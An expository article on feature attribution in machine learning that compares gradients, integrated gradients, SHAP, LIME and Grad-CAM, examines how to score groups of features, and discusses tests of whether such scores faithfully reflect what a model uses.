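# Faithfulness of feature attribution weights: does a score show how much a model uses a group of features?

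## Attribution scores, feature groups and weighted sums

Feature attribution is a family of machine learning techniques for explaining single predictions. A model takes an input with many parts, such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the columns of a credit file, and returns a number, for instance the probability that the photograph shows a wolf. An attribution method gives each part a score meant to show how much it mattered to that number. For photographs, software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the picture. Engineers use the scores to debug models, and lenders can use them to find the reasons for a loan refusal.

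Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested their scoring method, LIME, on a classifier with a flaw they had deliberately introduced. They trained it on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After the students also saw which image segments LIME scored highest, three still trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

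Here the scores correctly identified the snow, and anyone can check this because the snow was put there deliberately. Most models have no known answer to check against. If a heat map highlights the snow behind some other dog, the model may have relied on the snow, or the scoring procedure may have produced a plausible picture for some other reason. The map looks the same in both cases, so it can't show by itself whether the highlighted patches drove the prediction.

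### Weight, contribution and removal effect

A feature is one unit of the input. "How much a feature mattered" has several meanings, and they give different answers even in a model simple enough to work out by hand. The model $f = 2a + 5b$, for example, has two features, $a$ and $b$. For the input $a = 3$, $b = 0$, it predicts 6.

The weights are 2 and 5. A weight is the rate at which the output changes as its feature changes, so it depends on the feature's units. Measuring $b$ in metres instead of centimetres multiplies its weight by 100 but leaves the prediction the same. The contributions, which are the terms in the sum, are 6 and 0, so $b$ adds nothing to this prediction even though it has the larger weight.

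The removal effect is how much the output drops when a neutral value, called the baseline, replaces the feature's value. With a baseline of zero, the removal effects are 6 and 0, the same as the contributions. But zero is not always neutral. Suppose $a$ averages 1 and $b$ averages 2 in the data, and we use these averages as the baseline. Replacing $a$ takes the prediction from 6 to 2, an effect of 4. Replacing $b$ takes it from 6 to 16, an effect of −10, so $b$ has the larger removal effect in magnitude even though its contribution is 0.

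None of these numbers is wrong, and researchers have used more than one of them as "importance". *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model and takes the size of a pixel's weight as its importance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) starts from the practice of multiplying each weight by the feature's value. For the input above, $b$ ranks first by weight size but scores zero when its weight is multiplied by its value.

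Sundararajan and colleagues argue that some baseline is unavoidable, since attributing an outcome to a cause means comparing it with what would have happened without that cause. They suggest a black image for object recognition and an all-zero word vector for text. The choice of baseline can change the scores, as an example in Sarpong and Commey's survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows. The model is $f = x_1 x_2$ and the input is $(1, 1)$. Integrated gradients, a standard method described below, gives each feature ½ of the credit when the baseline is $(0, 0)$. It gives all the credit to $x_2$ when the baseline is $(1, 0)$, because only $x_2$ differs from the baseline. In lending, the baseline can be another applicant who passed. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares a refused applicant either with a broad group of people who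 only just passed or with passing applicants who have similar records, and notes that the scoring rule gives no reason to prefer either comparison.

### Scoring a finished model

A deep network has no single weight per feature to read off. Researchers have therefore devised post-hoc scores, which a separate procedure computes for a model that is already trained. Some of them have a property called completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction,

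$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x'),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$, $x$ the input and $x'$ the baseline.

The input gradient is the oldest and cheapest of the standard scores. It is the slope of the output with respect to each feature, usually without its sign:

$$\phi_i = \left| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|.$$

Simonyan and colleagues justify using the gradient by approximating the network near the image with a linear function, whose weights are exactly these slopes. The gradient is thus the deep-network equivalent of the weights 2 and 5, but it is not complete. It also fails wherever the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one feature, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the feature has raised the output from 0 to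 1.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, repairs this by collecting slopes all the way from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example above, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in the output. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points along the path approximates the integral.

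The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Let $v(S)$ be the prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Add the features one at a time in a random order, note how much the prediction changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average over all orders. With $d$ features, that average is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

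Each change starts where the last one stopped, so the scores are complete. The drawback is that the number of subsets doubles with every added feature.

SHAP applies this formula to machine learning models. The formula does not define what it means for a feature to be absent, so Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define $v(S)$ as the expected prediction given the known values of the features in $S$. They prove that, once $v$ is fixed, only one way of giving each feature an additive score satisfies completeness and two further conditions: absent features score zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much in every combination. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP score is $w_i (x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, the weight times the difference between the feature's value and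 its average. Software often uses a $v$ that takes less computation and fills in absent features without regard to the known ones. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions agree only if the features are independent.

LIME fits a small linear model around one prediction. For an image, it cuts the picture into segments of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, runs the classifier on each altered picture $z$, and looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

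$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2 + \Omega(w).$$

Here $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which segments were left in, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more influence to pictures close to the original, and the penalty term $\Omega$ keeps the number of non-zero weights small. The weights are the scores. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee completeness. Lundberg and Lee found the one choice of $\pi_x$ that makes the same regression return Shapley values when there is no penalty term. They call this version Kernel SHAP, and it is complete.

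Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, the kind that scans an image with small filters. The last filter layer holds a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, each recording where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score $y$ over the $Z$ cells of each grid, uses the result as that grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

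The heat map $L$ has only 14 × 14 cells for some well-known networks, and its values do not sum to the prediction. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, applied it to a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses, and the maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training photographs, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. This is some evidence that the classifier had relied on the features the maps highlighted, though counting the men and women in the photographs might have raised the same suspicion.

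For the linear model at $a = 3$, $b = 0$, most of these methods return one of the quantities calculated by hand above.

| Score | $a$ | $b$ | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 2 | 5 | No |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley value, baseline (0, 0) | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley value, baseline (1, 2) | 4 | −10 | Yes |
| SHAP, independent features with averages 1 and 2 | 4 | −10 | Yes |
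| LIME without penalty, baseline (0, 0) | 6 | 0 | Here yes, in general no |
| Grad-CAM | needs a convolutional network | | No |

Completeness makes the size and sign of a score meaningful, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out, because the scores are shares of a definite quantity in the units of the output. This is useful when the output is a price or a risk, but completeness constrains only the total. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with input $(1, 3)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, while the Shapley value gives each ½. Both pairs of scores add up to 1, and the researchers concede that preferring one pair is "somewhat subjective".

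### Why people score groups

Scores for 10,000 separate pixels are hard to read, and a single pixel means little. Practitioners therefore often score feature groups, which are sets of features that receive one number together, such as the pixels in an image segment, the words of a phrase or the related columns of a credit file. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) sorts the columns of a credit dataset from the scoring company FICO into ten groups. One group contains months since the oldest account opened, months since the newest account opened and average months on file, which all describe the length of a credit history. Some groups consist of columns that encode a single fact. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) splits "Home Ownership" into four yes-or-no columns before it enters the model, then adds the four scores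 back together.

Groups also help when features carry overlapping information. If two columns are near-duplicates, a method may split the credit between them so that neither stands out. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) addresses this by scoring the set directly. Grouping also makes Shapley values feasible to compute when there are many features. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) treats each group as one player in the Shapley formula. With 50 features in five groups, this cuts the number of terms by a factor of more than ten trillion.

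A group's score is not always the sum of its members' scores. For $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$, with every feature at 1 and a baseline of zero, scoring the features individually gives each one ⅓, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ together have ⅔. Scored as a pair against $x_3$, they get ½, because the formula now divides the total between two equally necessary players, the pair and $x_3$. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two calculations agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent. Credit data seldom meet these conditions. The Owen value is a compromise that first divides the total among the groups and then splits each group's share among its members. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) illustrates it with related signals of fraud.

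Group size is another complication, because a larger group can get a higher total merely by having more members. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, sums the scores inside each group and then scales down the totals of larger groups. After this scaling, complete scores no longer add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output.

A group's score also depends partly on how the features are grouped. Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard for grouping and suggest trying several groupings. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) ran LIME on biological images with four segmentation algorithms, and the parts identified as relevant varied strongly between algorithms. LIME's default algorithm agreed least with the regions that a human had marked, though human agreement is a poor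 test of what a model uses.

### Two routes to a group score

One way to score a group of features is to compute the score from outside, without changing the model. This works on models that are already in use, and LIME and Kernel SHAP require only the ability to run the model on altered inputs. The score comes from a calculation separate from the model's own, and it depends on every choice of baseline, sampling and grouping made in that calculation.

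The other route is to build the model so that its prediction is already a weighted sum over groups:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, h(x_{G_i}).$$

Here $x_{G_i}$ is the part of the input in group $i$, $h$ makes a prediction from that part alone, and $\theta_i(x)$ is the aggregation weight, a number that the model has learned to compute. The group's contribution is the product $\theta_i(x)\,h(x_{G_i})$. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) calls models of this form self-attributing neural networks and describes a way to convert an existing model into one that also learns the groups. Nobody has to estimate the contributions, because the model computes them itself and its prediction is exactly their sum.

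As with $2a + 5b$, a group's weight can differ from its contribution, which is the weight times the group's prediction. Suppose one group has a weight of 0.7 and a prediction of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.3 and a prediction of 4. Their contributions are 0.07 and 1.2, so ranking the groups by weight puts the smaller contribution first. A group's contribution can also differ from the effect of removing it, because the weights $\theta_i(x)$ depend on the input and blanking out one group can change the weight of every other.

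## What it means for a model to use a group of features

A model uses a group of features only if changing their values could change its output. Measuring how much it uses them also requires deciding how large a change to make, whether to change the features together or one at a time, and what values the other features have during the change. Researchers have made these choices in at least five ways, which can give different results even for a model with two inputs.

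Let $N$ be the set of all features and $G$ the group. As before, $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. For now, an absent feature has its baseline value.

Local sensitivity is how fast the output responds to small changes in the group. One way to condense the members' slopes into a single number is the length of the gradient over the group:

$$s_G = \sqrt{\sum_{i \in G} \left(\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right)^2}.$$

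This needs no baseline, but it covers only the immediate surroundings of the input. The joint removal effect involves a larger change. It sets every member of the group to its baseline value at once and leaves all other features as they are:

$$r_G = v(N) - v(N \setminus G).$$

Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, measure both the effect of removing a group and the effect of supplying it when all other features are absent, $v(G) - v(\varnothing)$. They measure these effects on prediction error instead of output. They make a group absent by shuffling its columns together across the rows of the dataset, so that the members stay consistent with one another.

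A group can also join when some of the other groups are present and some are not. The group Shapley value averages over all these situations. With $K$ groups, and with $T$ running over the collections of other groups, it is

$$\phi_G = \sum_{T \not\ni G} \frac{|T|!\,(K - |T| - 1)!}{K!}\,\big[v(T \cup G) - v(T)\big].$$

An ordered reveal uses a single order instead of the average. It starts from the baseline input, fills in the true values one group at a time, and credits each group with the change that follows:

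$$c_k = v(G_1 \cup \dots \cup G_k) - v(G_1 \cup \dots \cup G_{k-1}).$$

Finally, many practitioners score each feature separately and add up the members' scores, $\sum_{i \in G} \phi_i$. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) does this for networks that predict Alzheimer's disease and breast cancer stage from the activity of thousands of genes. It sums the scores of the genes in each biological pathway, then rescales the totals because some genes belong to several pathways. These scores also depend on the baseline. In the paper's model of fifteen-year mortality, age and sex got large scores when a 74-year-old man was compared with the general population, but comparing him with other older men removed the effect of sex and shrank that of age.

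### Three models with two inputs

Three example models each take the input $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, with a baseline of zero. The AND model, $x_1 x_2$, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The OR model, $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$, outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. In the cancellation model, $3x_1 - 3x_2$, the first input raises the output by 3 and the second lowers it by 3. The pair is the whole input in each model, so its group Shapley value equals its joint removal effect.

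| Measure | AND | OR | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local sensitivity of the pair | 1.41 | 0 | 4.24 |
| Removing $x_1$ alone; $x_2$ alone | 1; 1 | 0; 0 | 3; −3 |
| Removing both at once | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values of $x_1$; $x_2$ | ½; ½ | ½; ½ | 3; −3 |
| Sum of these Shapley values | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Credit to $x_1$; $x_2$ if $x_1$ comes first | 0; 1 | 1; 0 | 3; −3 |
| Credit to $x_1$; $x_2$ if $x_2$ comes first | 1; 0 | 0; 1 | 3; −3 |

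In the AND model, removing either input alone lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both. Adding up the single removal effects would give 2, twice the entire output. In the OR model, removing both inputs lowers the output from 1 to 0, but removing either one alone has no effect because the other is enough. The slopes are zero as well. Anyone who tested the inputs one at a time would wrongly conclude that the OR model uses neither.

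Shapley values average the credit over both orders of the inputs, which gives each input ½ in both the AND model and the OR model. They therefore don't distinguish two inputs that are both necessary from two that are each sufficient. Revealing the inputs in a single order does distinguish the models, because the second input gets all the credit in the AND model and the first gets it all in the OR model. However, this also gives different credit to two interchangeable inputs.

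In the cancellation model, the pair scores 0 on every measure except local sensitivity. That is correct as a net effect, because the pair doesn't change this output from its baseline value. But the model does use the pair, since removing either feature changes the output by 3. Adding the absolute values of the two features' scores gives 6, which reflects this use, but the scores then no longer add up to the change in the output.

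The same points apply to larger inputs if $x_1$ and $x_2$ each stand for a group of features. For example, they could be two passages of a document that a model needs together, or two that repeat the same fact.

### When a group's score differs from the sum of its members' scores

The previous section gave an example in which two features had Shapley values adding up to ⅔ but got ½ when scored as a pair. Au and colleagues explain such gaps by breaking the output into separate effects:

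$$v(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S} \epsilon_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} \epsilon_{ij} + \sum_{\{i,j,k\} \subseteq S} \epsilon_{ijk} + \dots$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the effect of feature $i$ alone, $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the extra effect of having $i$ and $j$ together, and so on. The Shapley formula splits each effect equally among the players involved. A group's share therefore grows with the number of its members involved if the players are features, but every group involved gets the same share if the players are groups. The product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ is a single three-way effect, so the pair $\{x_1, x_2\}$ gets $2/3$ of it by summing the two features' scores and $1/2$ by the group formula.

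Effects within one group make no difference to the comparison, and neither do two-way effects between groups, which both calculations split in half. Only effects that involve three or more features can leave a gap. Au and colleagues suggest using the gap to measure how much high-order interaction between groups a model has learned. This measure can miss some interactions, though, because a four-way effect with two features from each of two groups also splits evenly and leaves no gap.

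Dependence between features can also make the two calculations disagree when $v$ is the expected prediction given the known features. Jullum and colleagues simulated ten features and sorted them into three or five groups. For a linear model, the two calculations agreed when the features were independent and differed more as the correlation between groups rose. They also report a large gap for independent features in a model with curved interactions between pairs of features from different groups. That gap should be zero in exact arithmetic, because each interaction across groups involves only two features. It probably comes from estimating each expectation with 1,000 random draws.

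The gap matters in practice because the number of columns in a table often depends on how the data were recorded. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) describes a credit model with two columns for overdue payments, one for those less than three months late and one for those more than three months late, and a third column for income. For an applicant with 0, 40 and 20 in these columns, the Shapley values of the overdue columns add up to about ½. The same facts can be recorded as the total number of overdue payments and the number more than three months late. If the model is rewritten to match, so that every applicant gets the same prediction as before, the sum rises to about ⅔. As in the OR model, any non-zero column is enough to push the output from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and this applicant now has three non-zero columns instead of two. The group Shapley value of the overdue columns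 is ½ either way.

A summed score can even move in the wrong direction. Another model in the same paper is

$$f = \sigma(-10 + 10x_1 + 10x_2 - 10x_3),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ describe overdue payments. Raising $x_1$ from 2 to 4 while the other two stay at 2 can only increase the predicted risk. Yet the summed Shapley score of the overdue columns falls from 1.33 to about 1.17. At $x_1 = 2$, the third column could still pull the output down whenever it arrived before one of the overdue columns, and the overdue pair earned credit for undoing this. At $x_1 = 4$, it can do so less often, so there is less to undo. The group Shapley value stays at 1.00. With a model fitted to a public credit dataset, the researchers changed one applicant's record so that a payment 30 days late became 60 days late. The summed scores for overdue payments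 fell, both with Shapley values and with integrated gradients. The Owen value, which divides the total among the groups first, did not fall.

These cases are a reason to score the group as a unit when the question is about the group. They don't show that the group Shapley value is the only correct measure of use, since it still depends on how the other features are grouped.

### Used by the model or informative about the target

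So far, removing a feature has meant replacing it with a baseline value, and the result has depended only on the model. Some scores also depend on how the features vary together in the data, so they can give credit to a feature that the model never uses.

Suppose a table has two identical columns, $a$ and $b$, both with an average of 0, and the model is $f = 5a$. For a row with $a = b = 1$, removing $a$ changes the output by 5 and removing $b$ changes nothing. The quicker version of SHAP, which ignores the known features when it fills in the removed ones, also gives 5 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package, calls these marginal Shapley values. Conditional Shapley values, which follow Lundberg and Lee's original definition, give each column 2.5, because anyone who knows $b$ also knows $a$, so $b$ alone already gives an expected prediction of 5.

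Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same thing in health survey records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index some importance because it correlates with features the model uses, while marginal Shapley values gave it none.

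The same researchers argue that marginal and conditional scores suit different purposes. For a loan model, they ranked each applicant's features by each score and set the top-ranked features to their averages. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. This is almost true by construction, since in a linear model the marginal score is exactly the change that comes from setting a feature to its average. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000 and fitted a model that relies on as few genes as possible. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because it gave credit to genes that were left out of the model in favour of correlated ones. A biologist looking for causes would want that credit to appear, but it is not evidence that the model uses those genes.

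Computing a marginal value for $b$ requires running the model on rows where $a$ and $b$ differ, and the data contains no such rows. Conditional values avoid such rows but require a second model of how the features depend on one another. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the model under study does not necessarily contain this second model.

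Other scores that account for correlation treat duplicates in different ways. The score in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* measures how consistently a column rises and falls with the model's output. It never runs the model on altered inputs, so identical columns always get identical scores, and here $a$ and $b$ would both get the maximum of 1. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, score each passage of a prompt by the information it adds once all the other passages are known. They prove that two exact copies of a passage both score zero, just as both inputs of the OR model have a removal effect of zero. In their opening example, two people give the same directions to a café, and the first gets the credit while the second gets almost none, but their formula ignores order and would score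 both zero.

Retraining a model without a group of features can give a different result from shuffling the group. Au and colleagues built a dataset with three groups of ten features, in which the second group was a nearly exact copy of the first. In the trained model, shuffling the first group raised the squared error by 2.64, and shuffling the second raised it by 2.57. When they left out either of these groups and trained a new model, the error hardly changed, because the new model could rely on the other group. Leaving out the third group, which had no copy, and retraining raised the error by 1.01. The original model therefore used both of the first two groups, although a model trained with only one of them would have had about the same error.

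A model can need a feature that has no connection with the target, called a suppressor variable. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2013) gives an example with two channels of a brain recording. The first contains the signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, $x_1 = s + d$, and the second contains only the disturbance, $x_2 = d$. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$, with weights of 1 and −1, recovers $s$ perfectly, although the second channel alone carries no information about $s$.

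A channel that is almost uncorrelated with the class label can even have the larger weight. In another of their examples, the averages of two classes differ on the first channel but not on the second, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and the second has 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label. A surgeon who used the weights to locate the source of the signal could cut in the wrong place.

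Let $s = 2$ and $d = 3$, so the channels are 5 and 3 and the output is 2. Setting $x_2$ to its average of zero changes the output from 2 to 5, so its removal effect is −3. Its marginal Shapley value is also −3. If $s$ and $d$ are independent and have the same normal distribution with mean zero, the conditional Shapley values are 2.25 for the first channel and −0.25 for the second. All three scores are therefore nonzero for the second channel.

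Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, consider this a serious failing of the standard scores, including the gradient, LIME, integrated gradients and both kinds of SHAP. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will correct for age, so age will get a score. A doctor may then wrongly conclude that age matters for the disease, and an auditor may wrongly conclude that the model treats people differently because they are old. Haufe and colleagues also say that such cases cast doubt on the whole notion of a model "using a feature", because the output of a perfect model is statistically independent of the suppressor (here, age).

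That last step conflates a change in the real object with a change in the number that enters the algorithm. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) distinguishes the two. If the patient's heart beats harder, both channels rise together and the output stays the same, but editing only the number for $x_2$ changes the output. A claim about what the model computes is about changes to the number, and in that sense the model uses the second channel to remove the heartbeat from the prediction.

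Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues propose a different quantity for finding out where the signal is, the covariance between each feature and the model's output:

$$a_j = \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, f(x)).$$

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends a covariance-based attribution method from linear to nonlinear models. It computes the covariance near one input and replaces the model with a local linear approximation. In its test case, the features are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the target is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The ideal classifier depends on $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. LIME, Kernel SHAP and the gradient all credit $x_3$, while the new method brings its score almost to zero. The paper calls the credit a false positive, which is right if the score is meant to show which features contain information about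 the target, but a score of zero would misdescribe the classifier, because $x_3$ appears in both factors.

The unread copy and the suppressor are mirror images, and no single score can serve both purposes:

| | Copy $b$, which the model never reads | Suppressor $x_2$, which the model subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| Informative about the target by itself | Yes | No |
| Removal effect | 0 | −3 |
| Marginal Shapley value | 0 | −3 |
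| Conditional Shapley value | 2.5 | −0.25 |
| Covariance with the output | Positive | 0 |

Grouping features can remove the disagreement. If $a$ and $b$ form one group, its score is 5 by removal and by both kinds of Shapley value. If the two brain channels form one group, its score is 2 by all three methods, which equals the signal. But grouping requires knowing beforehand which features belong together, and the differences described above would return if the model had interactions between groups.

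### The promotion signal in a sales forecaster

Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, encountered several of these problems with a model of realistic size, a neural network that forecasts grocery sales for the retailer Corporación Favorita. The model covers 174,685 combinations of store and item. For each one, it uses the last 90 days of sales and a daily flag for whether the item was on promotion to predict sales for the next 16 days.

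Kechyn first computed a SHAP-style score for every day's sales figure and every day's flag, then added up the scores in each group. For items that were almost always on promotion, the promotion group's total could be almost zero, as if the model did not use promotions. Kechyn attributes this to groups with very few members and to positive and negative scores that cancel, as in the $3x_1 - 3x_2$ model. The background sample may also contribute. SHAP measures each input against this sample, so if the sample is mostly on promotion too, there is little difference to score. A total near zero would then be correct for that comparison, but it would not tell a shop manager how much the model uses promotions. The paper gives no figures for these items that would separate the two explanations.

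Kechyn therefore switched to an ordered reveal, which restores features in sequence, for example the seasonal pattern, then the recent trend, then the promotions. The baseline forecast plus the contributions exactly equals the final forecast.

An exact total can be divided among the groups in more than one way. Suppose a forecast multiplies a trend by a promotion factor. If the trend rises from 10 to 20 and the factor from 1 to 2, the forecast rises from 10 to 40. The trend gets 10 and the promotion gets 20 if the trend comes first, and the amounts swap if the promotion comes first. Both pairs add up to 30. Kechyn acknowledges that the order and the baseline affect each group's share, and presents this as the tradeoff for a decomposition that is exact and directly measured. But the group Shapley value is also exact and also consists of measured differences between forecasts. It would give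 the trend and the promotion 15 each, though with three groups it takes eight runs of the model instead of four.

How much this network relies on promotions remains uncertain. Training it without the promotion flags raised its error only slightly, from 0.6102 to 0.6137. As with the copied groups above, a new model can predict almost as well from past sales, but the original model may still use the flags heavily. In 40 series that had both promotion days and ordinary days, Kechyn also compared the average size of the SHAP-style scores on each. The median ratio was 1.02, and about a fifth of the series had a ratio above 2. Kechyn concludes that promotions matter for a minority of items. That is plausible, though a model can also use the fact that an item is not on promotion.

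Kechyn checked the scores against the model's behaviour with two tests on 30 randomly chosen series. The deletion test masks input positions from the highest-scoring to the lowest and measures how far the forecast moves. The insertion test starts from a baseline input and restores positions in the same order, measuring how quickly the original forecast returns. Each test compares the result with that of a random order. The average gap in favour of the scores was 0.217 for deletion and 0.271 for insertion, both statistically significant. The gaps varied widely between series, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.44, so a good average does not show that the explanation for any particular series is faithful.

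Kechyn treats these results as support for the ordered-reveal contributions. However, the tests rank single positions, whereas the ordered reveal assigns scores to whole groups, and the results change slightly with the random background sample that SHAP requires. The ranking therefore seems to come from the SHAP-style scores, whose group totals Kechyn had rejected. If so, the tests show that those scores order the positions better than chance, but the group contributions have not yet been tested.

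## What it means for a score to be faithful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents what the model does with a given input. Researchers broadly agree on this definition but disagree about how to test it, partly because "what the model does" can mean any of the quantities in the previous section. Two reasonable tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce a convincing paragraph for each prediction, but nothing ties the paragraph to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend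 and believes the accompanying explanation gives the model's real grounds. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

People can't test faithfulness by looking at explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge them would not need them. Explanations can also help their users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, even though every highlight would misdescribe the model. Faithful explanations can also differ from what a human would highlight. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, note that a classifier may recognise a car in a photograph partly by the road under it. A heat map that correctly highlighted the road would score worse when compared with a box that a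 human drew around the car. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, found no detectable correlation between how well highlighted words matched human choices and how well they scored on a test of faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg make two more recommendations that matter for models with built-in weights. They say that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as any post-hoc score. They also want researchers to measure to what degree an explanation is faithful for particular models and kinds of input. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so people who look hard enough will nearly always find an input on which it fails.

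### Tests that compare outputs

Most tests that avoid human judgement change the input, run the model again and compare its response with what the scores imply. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat the scores as a prediction of that response. They call the average squared error of the prediction infidelity:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I \cdot \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

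Here $I$ is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input, and $I \cdot \phi$ is the drop in output that the scores predict. Lower infidelity is better. The formula multiplies each score by the change in its feature, so it treats the score as a weight rather than a contribution. For the model $2a + 5b$, the scores 2 and 5 have an infidelity of zero however the tester draws $I$.

For most other models, the result depends on $I$. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient is the best explanation if $I$ is a tiny change to one feature. If $I$ sets one feature at a time to zero, the best scores, each multiplied by its feature's value, equal the effects of removing single features. If $I$ removes random sets of features with a particular weighting, they equal the Shapley values. A researcher who is free to choose the changes can therefore make any of these scores the best.

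In the AND model, removing either input lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both. The single removal effects of 1 and 1 add up to 2, which is too high for removing both inputs, while the Shapley values of ½ and ½ give the correct total but are too low for removing either input alone. No two scores, added together for the pair, can match the effects of all three removals.

If $I$ is always the whole difference between the input and the baseline, zero infidelity is equivalent to completeness, so some researchers test scores by measuring how far their total is from $f(x) - f(x')$. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods that are complete by construction pass this test trivially. Wrong scores can also pass, because the test depends only on their total. For $f = 2a + 5b$ at $a = 3$, $b = 0$, with a baseline of zero, scores of 0 for $a$ and 6 for $b$ would pass, even though the whole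 difference comes from $a$.

Other tests use the scores only to select features. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, propose two such tests. Let $R$ be the selected set, such as the ten highest-scoring words, and let $v(S)$ be the probability of the originally predicted class when the model receives only the features in $S$. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = v(N) - v(R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = v(N) - v(N \setminus R).$$

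Sufficiency is how far the output falls when the model receives only $R$, so low values are good, despite the name. Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls when $R$ is missing, so high values are good. Comprehensiveness is the joint removal effect of $R$ from the previous section.

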